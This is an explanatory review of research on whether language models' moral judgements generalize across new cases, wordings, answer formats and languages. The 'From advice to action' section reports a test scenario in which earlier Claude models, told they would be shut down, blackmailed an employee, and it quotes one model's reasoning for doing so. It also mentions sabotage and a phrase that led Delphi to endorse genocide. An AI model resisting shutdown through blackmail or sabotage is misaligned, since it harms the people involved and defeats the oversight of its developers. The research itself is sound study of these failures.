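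Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on how much the description of the case includes. If a hospital introduces a rule that nurses must report every error, and the question includes the rule, then $x$ has changed but $p(y \mid x)$ need not have. If the question leaves the rule out, the same event looks like concept shift. It can also be hard to establish that a case is new to a model, since few people outside the developer can search the pretraining text.

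### Two rules that fit the same cases

New combinations cause trouble because training examples can fit several moral rules equally well. Suppose that in the training examples, an act causes harm exactly when it comes from ill intent. The first two rows below show the combinations that occur in training, and the last two show those that never do.

| Case | "Harm is wrong" | "Ill intent is wrong" |
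|---|---|---|
| A nurse poisons a patient | Wrong | Wrong |
| A nurse gives the correct dose | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A pharmacy mislabels a bottle, and a careful nurse harms a patient with it | Wrong | Acceptable |
| A nurse tries to poison a patient but picks up a harmless bottle | Acceptable | Wrong |

A model would get every training example right whether it learned to condemn acts that involve harm, acts that involve ill intent, only acts that involve both, or acts that involve at least one of them. These four rules give different verdicts on accidental harm and failed attempts to cause harm, and nothing in the examples favours one rule over the others.

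A larger test of the same kind does not help. For any two rules $f$ and $g$,

$$|\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(g)| \le P_{\text{test}}\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big),$$

which means that their scores cannot differ by more than the share of test cases on which they disagree. If the test has 10,000 cases and harm and ill intent always go together, that share is zero and both rules score 100 per cent. If one case in a hundred is an accident, the scores differ by at most one percentage point, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide the difference. Twenty cases of accidental harm would be more informative than the whole of the original test. The tester has to think of accidents first, though, and has to know which two features to separate.

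Real training data contain plenty of accidents, so this particular confusion is unlikely in a modern model. But other features also tend to occur together. For instance, people usually describe serious wrongs in grave language, and a model could learn to respond to the language rather than to the wrong itself.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of ambiguity. They trained two copies of a small base model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. On new topics, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second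 endorsed more pro-American political positions. Because the two models differed only in the documents used in the earlier training, no test about cheese could have told them apart.

### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) was an early attempt to teach models moral judgement from labelled examples. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the language models of the time to predict the labels in ETHICS, their collection of more than 130,000 short examples covering justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. RoBERTa-large, one of the best models, got about 90 per cent of the ordinary test questions on everyday morality right, but only about 63 per cent of a harder set, on which guessing would get 50. The researchers had built the harder set by filtering out examples that models could solve from superficial cues, so some drop was inevitable, but one that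 large suggests that the cues accounted for much of the original score.

Delphi (2021), by Jiang and colleagues, was a model trained on about 1.7 million human moral judgements. It did well on held-out examples from the same collection, and its developers put it on a public website. Visitors soon found that adding a phrase could reverse an obvious verdict. For example, Delphi classed committing genocide as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". Happiness usually counts in an act's favour in the everyday situations that made up the training data, and few people would have thought to label a sentence that combined it with genocide.

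Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that this style of training works mainly when a new case resembles one in the training set. For example, annotators put kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother under the same moral heading, subversion of authority, although the sentences have almost nothing in common. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 model, to assign such headings. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples did not improve accuracy on new cases in one dataset and barely improved it in another, while the same model was almost perfectly accurate at telling positive from negative film reviews. The labels may explain part of the difference, because people can reasonably disagree about which heading fits a situation, and nobody can predict arbitrary choices.

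These failures are weak evidence of how often a 2026 assistant makes mistakes. Current models are much larger, usually reason before they answer, and learn from explanations and descriptions of good character as well as verdicts. Most would have no trouble with the question about genocide. But a high score on familiar cases is still consistent with more than one learned rule, so the score alone can't show which rule a model learned.

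### Training a framework into a model

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) tested whether a model can learn an ethical framework from some dilemmas and apply it to others. An and Du began with the 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey of models' moral beliefs. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out how a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would reason and which of the two actions each would choose. The choices differed in 171 scenarios. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 others for testing.

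The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each framework. A choice that matched the framework earned 3 points, a mismatched choice lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model could also earn up to 2 points for using the framework's vocabulary. A mismatched choice in perfect utilitarian language therefore earned at most 1 point, so imitating the style could never score higher than making the matching choice. The test prompts did not mention any framework.

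| Framework in training | Score before training | Best score during training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 | 0.757 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 | 0.450 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 | None |

The gains are in a score that exaggerates differences, not in the percentage of correct choices. An and Du calculate how often the model's choices fit each of the three frameworks, then convert the results with the kind of formula that turns token scores into probabilities. With a temperature of 0.1 in that formula, for instance, a model whose choices fitted utilitarianism 80 per cent of the time and each of the other frameworks 40 per cent of the time would score 0.96 for utilitarianism. The table also shows the best score reached on the test scenarios at any point in training, so a chance peak can inflate the result. The deontological model's score peaked halfway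 through training and then declined.

The utilitarian result is still large enough to show that the model learned something it could apply beyond the 119 training scenarios, but what it learned is less certain. In the examples printed in the paper, the second action is the drastic one: killing the wounded enemy, shooting the abuser, or helping a dying mother to end her life. According to the published label percentages, utilitarianism favours the second action in about 281 of the 680 scenarios, and deontology favours it in about 171. All three frameworks can therefore agree on the second action in at most 171 scenarios, so utilitarianism must favour it in at least 110 of the disputed scenarios, which also number 171. A model that had learned only to choose the drastic action would match the utilitarian label in nearly two-thirds of the disputed scenarios.

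An and Du call their test out-of-distribution, meaning that the test scenarios were not used in training. But both sets of scenarios come from the same collection, in the same format, with labels from the same model, so there may be hardly any shift in the sense used above. The result is better evidence that the model did not simply memorize answers than that it could apply a framework to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

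### From advice to action

A harder test is to change the kind of task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied models that had behaved well in conversation but badly as agents. In one fictional scenario, Claude runs a company's email, learns that an employee is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the employee is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models blackmailed the employee. The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, attribute this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat without tools.

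The obvious first remedy for misconduct was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example replies also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1 per cent.

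The researchers then tried examples much less like the test. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well on the three tests as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on them did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The results depended heavily on the quality of the explanations. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of misconduct rose back to 19 per cent.

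Training on near-copies can also bring a test score close to zero while leaving similar faults elsewhere, so the test stops being a useful warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues.

Training on documents alone had a smaller but considerable effect. In one experiment, documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

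Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) had found much less transfer. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well in fictional scenarios, a second on documents about AI systems choosing badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst, as expected. But the first two scored about the same on most tests of chat behaviour, and the second did better than the first on one of them. When the three acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

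The two results may be compatible. After the documents, OpenAI's models were trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. Anthropic's researchers measured the drop in blackmail after only a small amount of generic chat training. The benefits also survived reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at making the model harmless. Examples of good conduct may matter as well. Li and colleagues found that documents and such examples together reduced one model's rate of misconduct as an agent from 68 to 5 per cent, and that neither alone reduced it nearly as much. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories about AI systems in general, while those used by Li and colleagues explained the principles that the model itself was meant to follow.

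Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more favourable evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents design training methods against ten faults, such as deception, that had already been described and could be measured. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on larger models. However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on the Anthropic team that studies the internals of the company's models, so the assessment draws on experience with current systems, but it is a general judgement without an error rate.

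### More consistent but no better

If good explanations help judgement carry over, rewarding a model for good arguments might help too. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They rewarded the quality of the model's arguments, not its consistency, but it became more consistent as a side effect.

The researchers extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels as training material and used a logic solver to check that each was a real conflict, meaning that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, which gave 780 prompts.

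For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model then judged every pair of arguments twice, once in each order, making 56 comparisons. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for those longer than the rest of the group. The reward applied directly only to the visible answer, not to the private reasoning before it.

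The researchers then compared the model before and after training on three sets of cases not used in training. The first was Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios, each presented with its two actions in both orders. A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of a scenario, and here any flip is due to the order alone. The second was ELEPHANT, a benchmark of everyday requests for advice. It measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user appears to want, and framing acceptance, going along with the assumptions in a question when it should challenge them. For example, a nurse might ask how to tell a strict manager that nobody reports small errors any more. A reply accepts the framing if it helps with the wording but never asks whether leaving errors unreported is acceptable. The third set asks for the moral of a fable.

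| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model's moral judgement was steadier and more direct, but it sided with the storyteller about as often as before, questioned users' assumptions less, and did slightly worse on the one test with clear right answers. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that its judgement became more than twice as reliable. The trained model also described scenarios as ambiguous slightly more often than the original did, so its steadiness did not come from failing to notice moral conflict.

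De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that framing acceptance rose because training rewarded the model for reaching a verdict, which requires a premise, and the user's premise was the easiest to find. The reward did not penalize false premises. Their comparison with prompting fits this account. When they gave the untrained model four worked examples of decisive answers, flips fell to 2.1 per cent and framing acceptance rose to 29 per cent. But they did not test the explanation directly, for instance by checking whether the two changes occur together as training progresses. A simpler possibility is that a reply with fewer caveats has fewer places to question anything.

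The size of the rise is also uncertain. The model scored its own replies for framing acceptance, and those scores showed an increase of 2.3 percentage points. Scores from a larger model on the same replies showed an increase of 4.3 points, and the two sets of scores agreed only weakly on individual replies. Nobody checked either set against human judgement. The researchers ran each version of the training once, on one small model, so another run might give somewhat different numbers. Two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the private reasoning, showed the same combination of fewer flips and no fall in sycophancy.

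The experiment shows that a consistency score can improve substantially without any improvement in judgement, so a developer who selected models by that score could pick one that is worse at resisting a user's mistaken assumptions. The improvement also did not carry over to pairs of human-written arguments, where the trained model changed its preference with their order 38.5 per cent of the time, up from 29.9 per cent before training. The experiment does not show what would happen if developers rewarded consistency itself.

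### What a questionnaire can predict

Most of the moral tests described so far are questionnaires, in which a model reads about a case and gives a verdict. These verdicts may not reliably predict what the model will do as an agent. A questionnaire states the moral question, whereas an agent has to notice it in the middle of a task, among emails and tools, and often while pursuing a goal that conflicts with the moral answer. Moving from questionnaires to agentic tasks is therefore itself a distributional shift. Good answers support a prediction about conduct only if someone has shown that the answers correlate with conduct, which nobody has done for most questionnaires.

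OpenAI's experiment is a clear example of models' stated judgement differing from their conduct. Their answers to multiple-choice questions about whether an AI system in a story should deceive people or seek power separated the three models in the expected order, but their average conduct in the agent tests did not. A model can also recognize a wrong and commit it anyway, so it can give a reassuring answer about an act it would still carry out. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, Claude notes that using the affair as leverage could be considered blackmail, calls the matter an ethical grey area, and decides that its assigned goal matters more.

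Researchers can measure whether a model's answers about its values are connected to its conduct, and at least one study has found a connection. Kutasov and colleagues gave a series of experimental models different amounts and mixtures of documents about the constitution, then asked them open-ended questions about their values and put them through the blackmail test. Models that did better on the questions also tended to do better on the test. The researchers' advice experiment also suggests a connection, since training a model only to give good advice to people changed how it acted when it faced a dilemma itself.

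This correlation may not hold for models trained differently. All the models came from one developer and were trained on variations of the same material, so more of this training may have improved both scores without making either a reliable predictor of the other. Answers also depended on whether the researchers asked models what Claude thinks or what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who wants to use a questionnaire instead of observing an agent at work would need to compare questionnaire answers with behaviour in models with similar training, and repeat the comparison when the training changes.

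The argument also applies less to a model that only gives advice. When the nurse asks whether to report a missed multivitamin, the model's only action is its answer, and the nurse may act on it within minutes. A written scenario can come very close to that situation if it resembles what nurses really type, leaves out the background they leave out, and hints at the answer they seem to hope for.

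## Changes of wording and answer format

A framing effect is a change in a model's verdict caused by how a case is presented and not by any morally relevant difference. The presentation can vary in wording or answer format. A nurse might describe the same missed multivitamin as a worry, a complaint about a colleague or a neutral summary, and an app might ask the model to answer with a letter, a rating or a paragraph. To test for a framing effect, a researcher keeps the facts fixed, varies one feature of the presentation, and checks whether the verdict changes more often than it would by chance. The test can fail if rewriting the story alters its facts, if two features change together, or if researchers measure chance variation differently from changes of verdict.

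### Rewriting everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest test on everyday cases, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eleven altered versions of each post. Three had a surface edit, such as an added sentence about the weather, two changed what the researchers call the point of view, and six added a persuasive remark.

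Four models gave 129,156 judgements of the altered posts. They chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. A judgement counted as a flip if it differed from the model's majority verdict in three runs of the original post. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test of the instructions, on 100 unaltered posts.

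| Model | Any disagreement in three identical runs | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

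The researchers treat the first column as the noise floor and conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond chance, because the 7.5 per cent flip rate lies within the models' range of 4 to 13 per cent. This comparison understates the effect of the edits. The first column counts a post if any of three runs differs, whereas the flip rate counts it only if one new answer differs from the majority of three. If a model gives one verdict 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, three runs will show some disagreement 27 per cent of the time, but a fourth answer will differ from their majority only about 12 per cent of the time. For any model that varies between two verdicts, the chance flip rate is between a third and two-thirds of the noise floor. Chance alone should therefore flip roughly 3 to 6 per cent of verdicts, so the surface edits probably had a small additional effect.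 GPT-4.1's flip rate exceeds its noise floor even on the researchers' measure.

Some of that small effect may come from changed facts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that every one kept its core conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

### Whether the narrator matters

The flip rate of 24.3 per cent under a change of point of view is far above any version of the noise floor, but it combines two rewrites. The first retold the story in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", and flipped 27.3 per cent of verdicts. The second kept the first person of the original posts, removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?". It flipped 21.3 per cent. Both rewrites also came with a new prompt and new names for the verdicts. Most of the instability therefore appeared without a change of point of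 view, and the third-person version added only six percentage points. The forum's vocabulary, or the names of the verdicts, may matter more than the point of view.

A real change of narrator would probably also matter morally, because it changes the evidence for the events even though the events stay the same. If a nurse writes that a colleague "never checks anything", a careful adviser might suspect a grudge. A neutral summary containing the same claim presents the carelessness as established. A model that gave different advice in the two cases could be responding sensibly to the difference in evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can alter how the story conveys agency, intent and social distance, all of which can matter morally.

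If models were discounting self-serving narrators, though, they should blame the narrator less when the story is retold neutrally. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,852 went towards blame and 1,254 away from it. This fits better with models siding with whoever is speaking to them, but the evidence is weak because the count includes the rewrite in which the narrator still speaks. A cleaner test would name the source in every version, for example "according to the nurse who found the error", and change only the grammar.

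The persuasive remarks flipped 10.8 per cent of verdicts, and some backfired. In one post, a man had questioned his anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, and three of the four models judged no one to be at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three models judged him to be at fault. Across all posts, self-justification of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Other remarks, such as an admission that the narrator had behaved this way before, add a fact, so a flip after one of them may reflect the new fact rather than the framing.

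Flips were more common when the model's answers to the original post already varied. Where about 98 per cent of those answers gave the same verdict, the fitted chance of a flip was 15 to 25 per cent. Where they were as spread out as a 65 to 35 split, the chance was 35 to 55 per cent. The verdict that no one was at fault was especially unstable. The paper gives two flip rates for it, 30.2 and 54.0 per cent, both several times the 8.9 per cent for verdicts against the other party.

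### Changing the instructions

Developers also choose how an app asks for a verdict, and users rarely see the instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied them on 1,200 original and altered posts. One prompt asked for the verdict and then an explanation, a second reversed the order, and a third moved the instructions into the system message, where a developer's standing instructions go. All three prompts listed the five verdicts. The verdicts matched across prompts only 67.6 per cent of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

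The paper concludes that the choice of prompt matters more than any change to the story. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers selected the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1's answers were split equally among four verdicts. Verdicts against the other party are the most stable kind, and they made up 55.6 per cent of all verdicts on the original posts but only a quarter of this sample. A sample with the ordinary mix of cases would probably show fewer flips. Even so, moving the same instructions from one message to another changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the 100 unaltered posts, which is too many for the sampling to explain.

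In a fourth condition, the models received the post with no instructions, and 55 per cent of verdicts changed. Part of this change comes from the scoring, because a second model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories. On a check sample, it matched two human raters only 47.5 and 55.9 per cent of the time, while the raters matched each other 67.8 per cent of the time. The scoring was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, and the share of verdicts putting the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Someone who pastes in a story is therefore much less likely to be told they were wrong than someone whose app asks for a verdict.

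Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options biased the results.

### The yes-no bias

Bias from wording is easiest to see when a question has only two answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with human participants on moral dilemmas. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while the human participants did not. These models' decisions about the same physical action therefore depended on how the question was phrased. A model with this bias would tend to answer "no" both to a nurse who asks whether to report a colleague's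 error and to one who asks whether to let it go.

The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the bias persisted when the researchers used more naturalistic dilemmas. The researchers suspect that post-training introduced or amplified the bias, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

A model that tends to say "no" might be avoiding the word "yes", favouring whichever option comes last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these causes, Huang varied the form of the question while keeping each dilemma's story the same. The tests put 20 established dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they requested. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, each in a fresh conversation.

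The basic unit is a flip pair, two questions about one decision in which "yes" and "no" exchange roles. Take "Do you approve of reporting the error?" and "Do you oppose reporting the error?". Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favours reporting when "yes" means reporting, and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when "no" means reporting. Rescaling each to run from −1 (never) to +1 (always) gives $2p_+ - 1$ and $2p_- - 1$. Now suppose that each score combines a stance $z$, which is the same for both questions, with a pull $b$ towards "yes". The pull favours reporting in the first question and counts against it in the second:

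$$2p_+ - 1 = z + b, \qquad 2p_- - 1 = z - b.$$

Adding the equations and dividing by two gives the stance, and subtracting them and dividing by two gives the pull:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

If a model answers "yes" to the first question 60 per cent of the time and "no" to the second 90 per cent of the time, then $z = 0.6 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$. The model leans towards reporting and also towards answering "no". With the same $z$ but $b = 0$, it would favour reporting 75 per cent of the time under both questions. A tester who asked only one question would record 60 or 90 per cent, depending on which one they asked.

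Any two probabilities can be split this way, so $z$ is the model's real leaning only if the pull is equally strong in both questions and "approve" and "oppose" are true opposites.

Huang repeated each pair with "no" printed first to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. The measured pull is the word effect plus the position effect when "yes" comes first, and the word effect minus the position effect when "no" comes first. Half the sum of the two measurements therefore gives the word effect, and half their difference gives the position effect.

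Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall pull, −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. A model with this pull and no stance of its own would answer "no" to both questions about 95 per cent of the time. The exact size of the pull is uncertain because fewer than half of the planned sets of answers for this model were complete and readable.

### How an audit can miss a pull

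A balanced yes/no audit asks both questions in both printed orders and passes a model whose word and position effects are near zero. Such a model can still have a strong preference for affirming whatever the question proposes. Every "yes" answer both uses the word "yes" and affirms the proposal, so the audit measures only the sum of the model's preferences for the word and for affirming. If these have opposite signs, they offset each other.

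Suppose an audit asks a model whether it approves of reporting and whether it opposes reporting. The model has no view on reporting, but it has a pull of 0.4 towards affirming and a pull of 0.4 away from the word "yes". If it must answer yes or no, the pulls cancel, so it answers "yes" to each question half the time and its measured bias is zero. If it can instead answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, the aversion to the word "yes" no longer applies, and it answers "A" to each question 70 per cent of the time.

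Huang isolated the preference for affirming by using letters as answers, varying which letter meant yes and which came first, and averaging over the combinations. In the yes/no test, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a word effect of only −0.03, and its overall pull was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With letters, its pull towards the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest of any configuration. The pull also appeared with numerals, symbols and other labels, at every reasoning setting. A balanced audit would therefore rank this model among the best and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the worst, though both have large pulls.

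However, the figure of +0.42 depends on the pair of verbs. Huang repeated the test on this model, replacing "approve" and "oppose" with whole questions that each proposed one of the two courses of action. The pull towards affirming fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of the estimates was clearly different from zero. A nurse is more likely to ask "Should I report it?" or "Should I let it go?" than to ask whether the model opposes reporting, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to ordinary advice. The larger figure matters for automated checks that ask a model to approve or oppose an action.

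### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering reduces some of these biases, but not reliably. It shrank Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall pull, which was −0.91 without reasoning, by about 0.70, and it made smaller improvements in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. In GPT-5.4-mini the pull grew from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. GPT-5.6-Luna's overall yes/no pull barely changed with more reasoning, but its hidden pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that the yes/no result alone would not show.

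Models do not always reason when asked to. Huang found that, at the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens in 99.1 per cent of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 96.5 per cent.

The amount of reasoning also varies greatly between developers. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, first with reasoning off or minimal, then on a light setting. The average number of reasoning tokens per call ranged from 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B. Switching modes changed the majority verdict on only 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios. Some of these changes are due to chance, since three repeats in the same mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

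Reasoning also seemed to bring the five models closer together on 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so a second round of noisy answers would probably show somewhat more agreement even if reasoning had no effect.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models designed to reason at length. Changing the prompt still flipped 19.4 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 22 to 28 per cent for the ordinary models under comparable changes. The reasoning models rechecked their conclusions more often on scenarios where their verdicts were unstable. Hard cases probably prompt both rechecking and changes of verdict, so visible rechecking is a sign of a difficult case rather than a reliable answer.

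### What stays the same

Simple paraphrasing seems to have little effect on current models' moral verdicts. Madur wrote ten pairs of scenarios with the same meaning but different wording, and each of the five models gave matching verdicts on nine or all ten pairs in both modes. This is encouraging, but ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. A model with a 20 per cent chance of flipping on each pair would still match on at least nine of ten about 38 per cent of the time.

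Earlier measures suggested much worse performance. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) used a model to infer the moral rule of thumb behind each answer to a paraphrased question, then scored how similar the rules were. The best of eleven models scored 0.681, with higher scores meaning more consistency. That score is weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer. It also can't be compared with a flip rate, because a model could give the same verdict every time while wording its reasons differently.

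Translation is a larger change than paraphrase. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. The researchers varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately to find out which one such differences came from. They tested nine models on 847 dilemmas of Western origin and 1,048 of Chinese origin.

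On the Western dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. The results on the Chinese dilemmas were similar. Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient. In most models, the two changes flipped about the same number of individual verdicts. Changing the reasoning language affected average severity more because its flips tended to go in the same direction, while more of the flips from changing the story language cancelled out.

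The relative importance of different moral concerns in the models' verdicts changed much less. The researchers estimated how strongly each of several concerns, such as care, loyalty and fairness, predicted a harsh verdict, and ranked the concerns for each language condition. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88. The models seem to have applied similar priorities with a different threshold for blame.

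The models' highest flip rates ranged from 16 to 37 per cent, but these are hard to interpret. The researchers collected only one answer per condition, so they could not measure how often answers would change if the same prompt were repeated, which can happen even at temperature zero. To get Chinese reasoning, the prompt also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to adopt the values it associates with one. When the researchers asked for Chinese reasoning with English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some difference in advice could also be justified if a nurse's language gives information about the rules and expectations where she works.

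The best evidence that models have an underlying leaning despite these effects comes from Huang, who compared three estimates of each model's stance on each dilemma, taken from ratings, paired yes/no answers and free text. The free-text stance had a median correlation of 0.87 with each of the other two, and the correlation was positive in every configuration tested. A correlation like this means that the methods rank a model's dilemmas in much the same order, from those where it most favours breaking a rule for a greater good to those where it least does, though they could still disagree about the verdict on a dilemma near the middle. The dilemmas were well known and their text was fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone rewrites the story.

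### Why the results differ

A model can look nearly immune to framing in one study and fickle in another, partly because the cases differ in difficulty. Huang describes the relation with a simple curve. If $\theta$ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, $m$ is its susceptibility to a framing and $s$ is how gradually its answers change around the point of indifference, then the probabilities in a flip pair are

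$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}.$$

Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. If the model is indifferent on a dilemma ($\theta = 0$), the framing moves its probability of favouring an act from 27 to 73 per cent. If its stance is strong ($\theta = 0.8$), the same framing moves the probability only from 95 to 99 per cent. The susceptibility is the same in both dilemmas, but a test made up of clear cases would hardly detect it.

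This helps explain why the paraphrase results differ from the Reddit results. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios without reasoning, which suggests that most of the scenarios were fairly clear. People who post to a forum for judgement are more likely to describe a conflict in which both sides have a case. Madur's paraphrases also kept the prompt and the answer options, whereas the rewrites that caused the most trouble on the Reddit posts came with new instructions and new verdict names.

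The number of verdicts also affects the flip rate. With five verdicts, a move from "everyone is at fault" to "the narrator is at fault" counts as a flip, though both blame the narrator. When the point of view changed, only 55.1 per cent of the flips altered whether the narrator was to blame. Counting only those flips reduces the rate from 24.3 to about 13 per cent, which allows a fairer comparison with a study that uses two verdicts.

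Most of the models Huang tested are much newer than the four ordinary models in the Reddit study, but Huang found no steady improvement with release date or size, and every configuration showed at least one measurable pull. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning was affected by the answer word, its position and its label. At its maximum reasoning setting, all of these effects were small. Huang could not establish whether this configuration resists framing or whether its answers to these 18 familiar dilemmas (the 20, minus two that some models refused) are so decided that a pull would barely show.

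## Changes of circumstance and conversation

A model's verdict should stay the same when only the wording of a question changes, but it may need to change when the facts do. Suppose a model has advised the nurse to let the missed multivitamin go. If she then adds that it is raining, the advice should not change. If she adds that the same colleague also missed a dose of insulin that morning, it probably should. A test needs both relevant and irrelevant additions, because otherwise a model could pass by always changing its advice or by never changing it.

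A relevant fact does not always reverse the verdict. The insulin strengthens the case for reporting, but a model that had already recommended a report has no reason to change its verdict. Researchers therefore need to measure which side a model takes, how strongly it favours that side, and in which direction the new fact shifts its judgement.

This double requirement follows from the account of moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026). The paper distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that told every nurse to report every error would perform well on a ward where most errors were serious, but its advice would not depend on how serious an error was. An article from UAB, one co-author's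 university, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision for which people would first need evidence of competence. One way to get such evidence is to add or remove a consideration and see whether the verdict changes.

### How far new facts move a verdict

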